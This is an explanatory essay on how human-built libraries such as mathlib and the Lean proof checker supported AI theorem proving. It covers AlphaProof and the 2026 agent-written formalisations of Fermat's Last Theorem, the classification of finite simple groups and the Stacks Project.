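Mathlib supplied examples of human proofs, the vocabulary for stating problems, and theorems to use in a proof. The reward came from Lean. Each step subtracted one point, so a five-step proof scored −5 and a twelve-step proof −12, which favoured short proofs. An incomplete proof got no credit for sounding convincing. By contrast, the path reward in Kansal and Jha's medical experiment gave a false statement about a drug the same credit as a true one.

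There were over 250 machine-translated problem statements for every human proof step from mathlib. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the translated problems came without proofs, but most of the practice came from those problems. They were translated from a million problems written by people.

A mistranslation does much less harm here than in Cyc, where it could put a false statement into the knowledge base. If Gemini leaves a condition out of a mathematics problem, AlphaProof gets a different problem, but it can still learn from proving or disproving it. Accurate translation matters when someone wants the answer to a particular question, so people translated the 2024 IMO problems by hand.

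AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. An early version of AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Contestants have nine hours for all six problems, while AlphaProof spent up to three days on a single one.

### The library's share and the checker's

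AlphaProof's success does not show how much mathlib contributed, because no published experiment seems to have retrained it without mathlib's proofs. However, three studies of other systems removed or replaced part of what a library supplies.

Bansal and colleagues at Google (2019) trained systems to prove theorems in HOL Light, an older proof checker with its own hand-written library. One system learned only from human proofs. Another saw no human proofs and learned by trying to prove the library's theorems, with the checker's verdict as its reward. It could use earlier theorems from the library, and a simple word-matching search helped select which ones to try. The system without human proofs did better than the one trained only on them, and nearly as well as one trained both ways.

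Xin and colleagues at DeepSeek (2024) compared two kinds of training data for a Lean system, testing it on miniF2F, a set of problems mostly from school competitions. The starting model solved about 28 percent of the problems. Training it on mathlib raised this to about 31 percent, while training it instead on machine-translated problems with machine-written, Lean-checked proofs raised it to about 43 percent. The machine-made data had an advantage in this comparison because it was 13 times as large and its problems were more like those in the test.

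In their LeanDojo project, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on mathlib's proofs, with and without a search of mathlib that added relevant theorems to its input. The search raised the share of new theorems the model could prove from 47.6 to 51.2 percent. For theorems whose proofs needed at least one theorem never used in the training proofs, the share rose from 23.2 to 26.3 percent.

| What the researchers changed | What stayed | Result |
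|---|---|---|
| No human proofs to learn from | Human-written theorems, checker | Nearly as good as with human proofs |
| Machine-made proofs instead of mathlib's | Mathlib's vocabulary, checker | A much larger gain, from much more data |
| No search through mathlib | Training on mathlib, checker | 3 to 4 points lower |

Human proofs therefore seem useful mainly as a start, and a checker and a large supply of problems can take a system much further. But all three experiments kept the library's definitions. Most of the problems couldn't be stated without them, so a gain from the checker also depends on the people who wrote those definitions. A sharper test would keep mathlib's definitions but withhold all its theorems, so that a system would have to prove any it needed.

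### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state. If n is at least 3, there are no positive whole numbers a, b and c with:

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, with help from Richard Taylor on a gap in an earlier version. In outline, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose there were a solution. Its numbers would define an unusual curve, the Frey curve.
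2. Wiles's argument shows that this curve must come from a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry.
3. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then leads to a modular form of a particular simple type.
4. No such form exists, so there was no solution.

In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, began leading a project to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he had a five-year grant for the work. In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete proof that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days in August. The agents used a general-purpose research model and produced about six billion output tokens.

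Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. It records which statements are still unproved and describes each one in plain English, so an agent can search for an existing proof before writing a new one. The agents were in effect building a knowledge base and retrieving from it as they worked.

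Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* lists the human contributions to its proof. The proof builds on mathlib, and its opening follows the Imperial project's plan. The agents adapted 106 files from that project and from flt-regular, an earlier Lean proof of a special case. The rest of the proof follows Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's published explanation of Wiles's argument. The humans in charge sometimes suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

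Those 106 files are a tiny share of the 60,475 that Ullrich counted in the proof. Mathlib contributed much more, though its contribution is harder to measure. The agents relied on its existing definitions of rings, groups and complex functions, but they also ran into its quirks. One file failed because two unrelated things in mathlib are both named Gamma, and Claude had to work out which one Lean should use.

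Mathlib also provided a statement of the theorem, and a program confirmed that the agents' final statement matched it. A reader who trusts Lean therefore only has to check that one line and a few familiar definitions, and can let the computer check the other 13 million lines. The Next Web reports that Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool.

Lean could not stop the agents from trying to prove false statements. Other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and this caught several false ones. On the last day, Claude admitted that it had approved a false lemma because it had wrongly cancelled a multiplication. The same mistake on a clock would be to conclude that 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock are the same time because doubling either gives 2 o'clock. Lean would never have accepted a proof of the lemma, but the agents could have spent days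 looking for one.

### The classification of finite simple groups in 24 days

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. By the classification theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages.

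Parts of it already existed in formal languages. In 2012, Georges Gonthier and colleagues finished a proof of the odd-order theorem, an early step, in the proof checker Coq. The proof took about 170,000 lines. Reservoir's *odd-order* presents the first version in Lean, which was completed in July 2026 and builds on mathlib.

*AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes another project, led from Tsinghua University, in which AI agents proved that theorem and three later ones between January and August 2026. The network leading to the last theorem contains 30,298 statements, and its longest chain of dependencies has 458 levels.

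In a Lean community (2024) discussion, one participant thought it hopeless to ask people to formalise the whole classification of finite simple groups and suggested making it a challenge for AI. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) announced that Axiom's agents had formalised it in 24 days.

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Released | September 2026 | October 2026 |
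| Time | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | 43.1 million lines |
| Results | 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas | 2.05 million declarations, which include definitions |
| Human direction | Occasional suggestions about priorities | Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents |

Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count 715 papers and books in the project and show the initial plan they gave the agents. Some of the people involved, including Bhavik Mehta and Kenny Lau, had earlier helped write mathlib.

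Mathlib's own share is difficult to quantify, but the library had many of the basic definitions. Lean's *Feit–Thompson odd-order theorem* notes that mathlib could state that theorem without any new definitions. Stating the full classification of finite simple groups takes more work because it requires defining all the families and sporadic groups. Van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, had already written such a statement using mathlib, without the proof.

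This longer statement makes the result harder to trust at a glance than Fermat's Last Theorem. If a definition described the wrong sporadic group, Lean could still accept a proof that used it consistently, so people who know the subject have to read the definitions.

### Would the agents still need mathlib?

Hanson's 2008 prediction about Cyc nearly came true for mathlib. Later AI systems imported a large body of logic that people had written by hand and that anyone may use freely. They did not have to translate it, because they wrote their own proofs in the same language.

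That does not prove that the agents needed mathlib. Anthropic's proof is more than five times the size of mathlib, so mathlib has fewer than about 2.6 million lines. At their average pace of 1.2 million lines a day, the agents could write that much in just over two days. Human-written Lean is usually more compact and more carefully designed, so this comparison probably makes mathlib look easier to replace than it is.

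Removing the library from the agents' computers would not settle the question either. Mathlib is public, so the model was almost certainly trained on it and might reproduce much of it from memory. A clean control would need a model trained without mathlib. That model would be expensive to train, and it would probably have been trained on far less Lean code of any kind.

The Stacks Project is a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have written together since 2005. In November 2026, Axiom's agents turned it into 16 million lines of Lean. In *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, the company writes that this was only possible because the Lean and mathlib communities had spent years building a library and the abstractions to organise it. This is Axiom's account rather than a test result, but the company had no obvious reason to share the credit.

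### Agents as the authors of the library

The three projects of autumn 2026 total about 72 million lines, more than 27 times the size of mathlib. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, compares Lean with Python and says people no longer need to write either by hand.

Machine-written proof libraries like these can contain knowledge that was not already in the models that wrote them, because agents can search for proofs in Lean and the checker rejects the failures. Axiom's project found 34 notable places where the published classification needed correction or a different route, and it produced a new result in group theory. GPTKB and similar knowledge bases, by contrast, contain little that was not already in the model that generated them.

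It is less certain that anyone will use these libraries. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists argue that the value of a formal proof lies in what people can do with it afterwards, since nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem. They think the Fermat code probably has little lasting value. They also describe a team working on sphere packing, the problem of fitting balls together as densely as possible. After the company Math, Inc. produced an AI-written proof, the team found it easier to discard the code and start again, still with AI, than to clean it up.

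Buzzard had sounded more optimistic in September, when he told Anthropic that AI-written proofs were "now robust enough to be built upon". The two views are compatible, because the code was solid enough for the agents to build thousands of theorems on one another's work, but they proved the deep theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem requires. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the original papers. It found no mathematical error, but some results applied only to Frey curves and others used different definitions from the papers. Someone working on another kind of curve would have to prove more general versions of the Frey curve results.

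Mathlib's reviewers try to prevent this by asking for general statements and short proofs. *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* (Testa, 2026) argues that well-chosen lemmas help automatic systems as well as people, because the right one is there when a proof needs it. Testa calls choosing them "more of an art than an automated process". He also worked on the Tsinghua project, so he has direct experience with AI. Anthropic acknowledges that its proof is not yet in a form mathlib would accept.

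For some new results, a formal proof is valuable even if nobody reuses it. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, came with a written proof that Avigad and colleagues call mostly incomprehensible. They have little doubt that the solution is correct, because Lean checked the formal version. They also warn that many of the written results in a later OpenAI collection differ from their Lean versions. In those cases, Lean may have checked a different claim from the one people read.

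Axiom designed its Stacks library for reuse and linked each Lean declaration to the matching entry in the original. A fair test would give the same agents either mathlib alone or mathlib with the Stacks library, and ask them to formalize recent theorems in algebraic geometry that are in neither. If the Stacks library is well made, agents that have it should finish sooner and write less code. A third group could receive the same results in ordinary English, which would show whether the benefit came from having them in Lean or just from having them written down.
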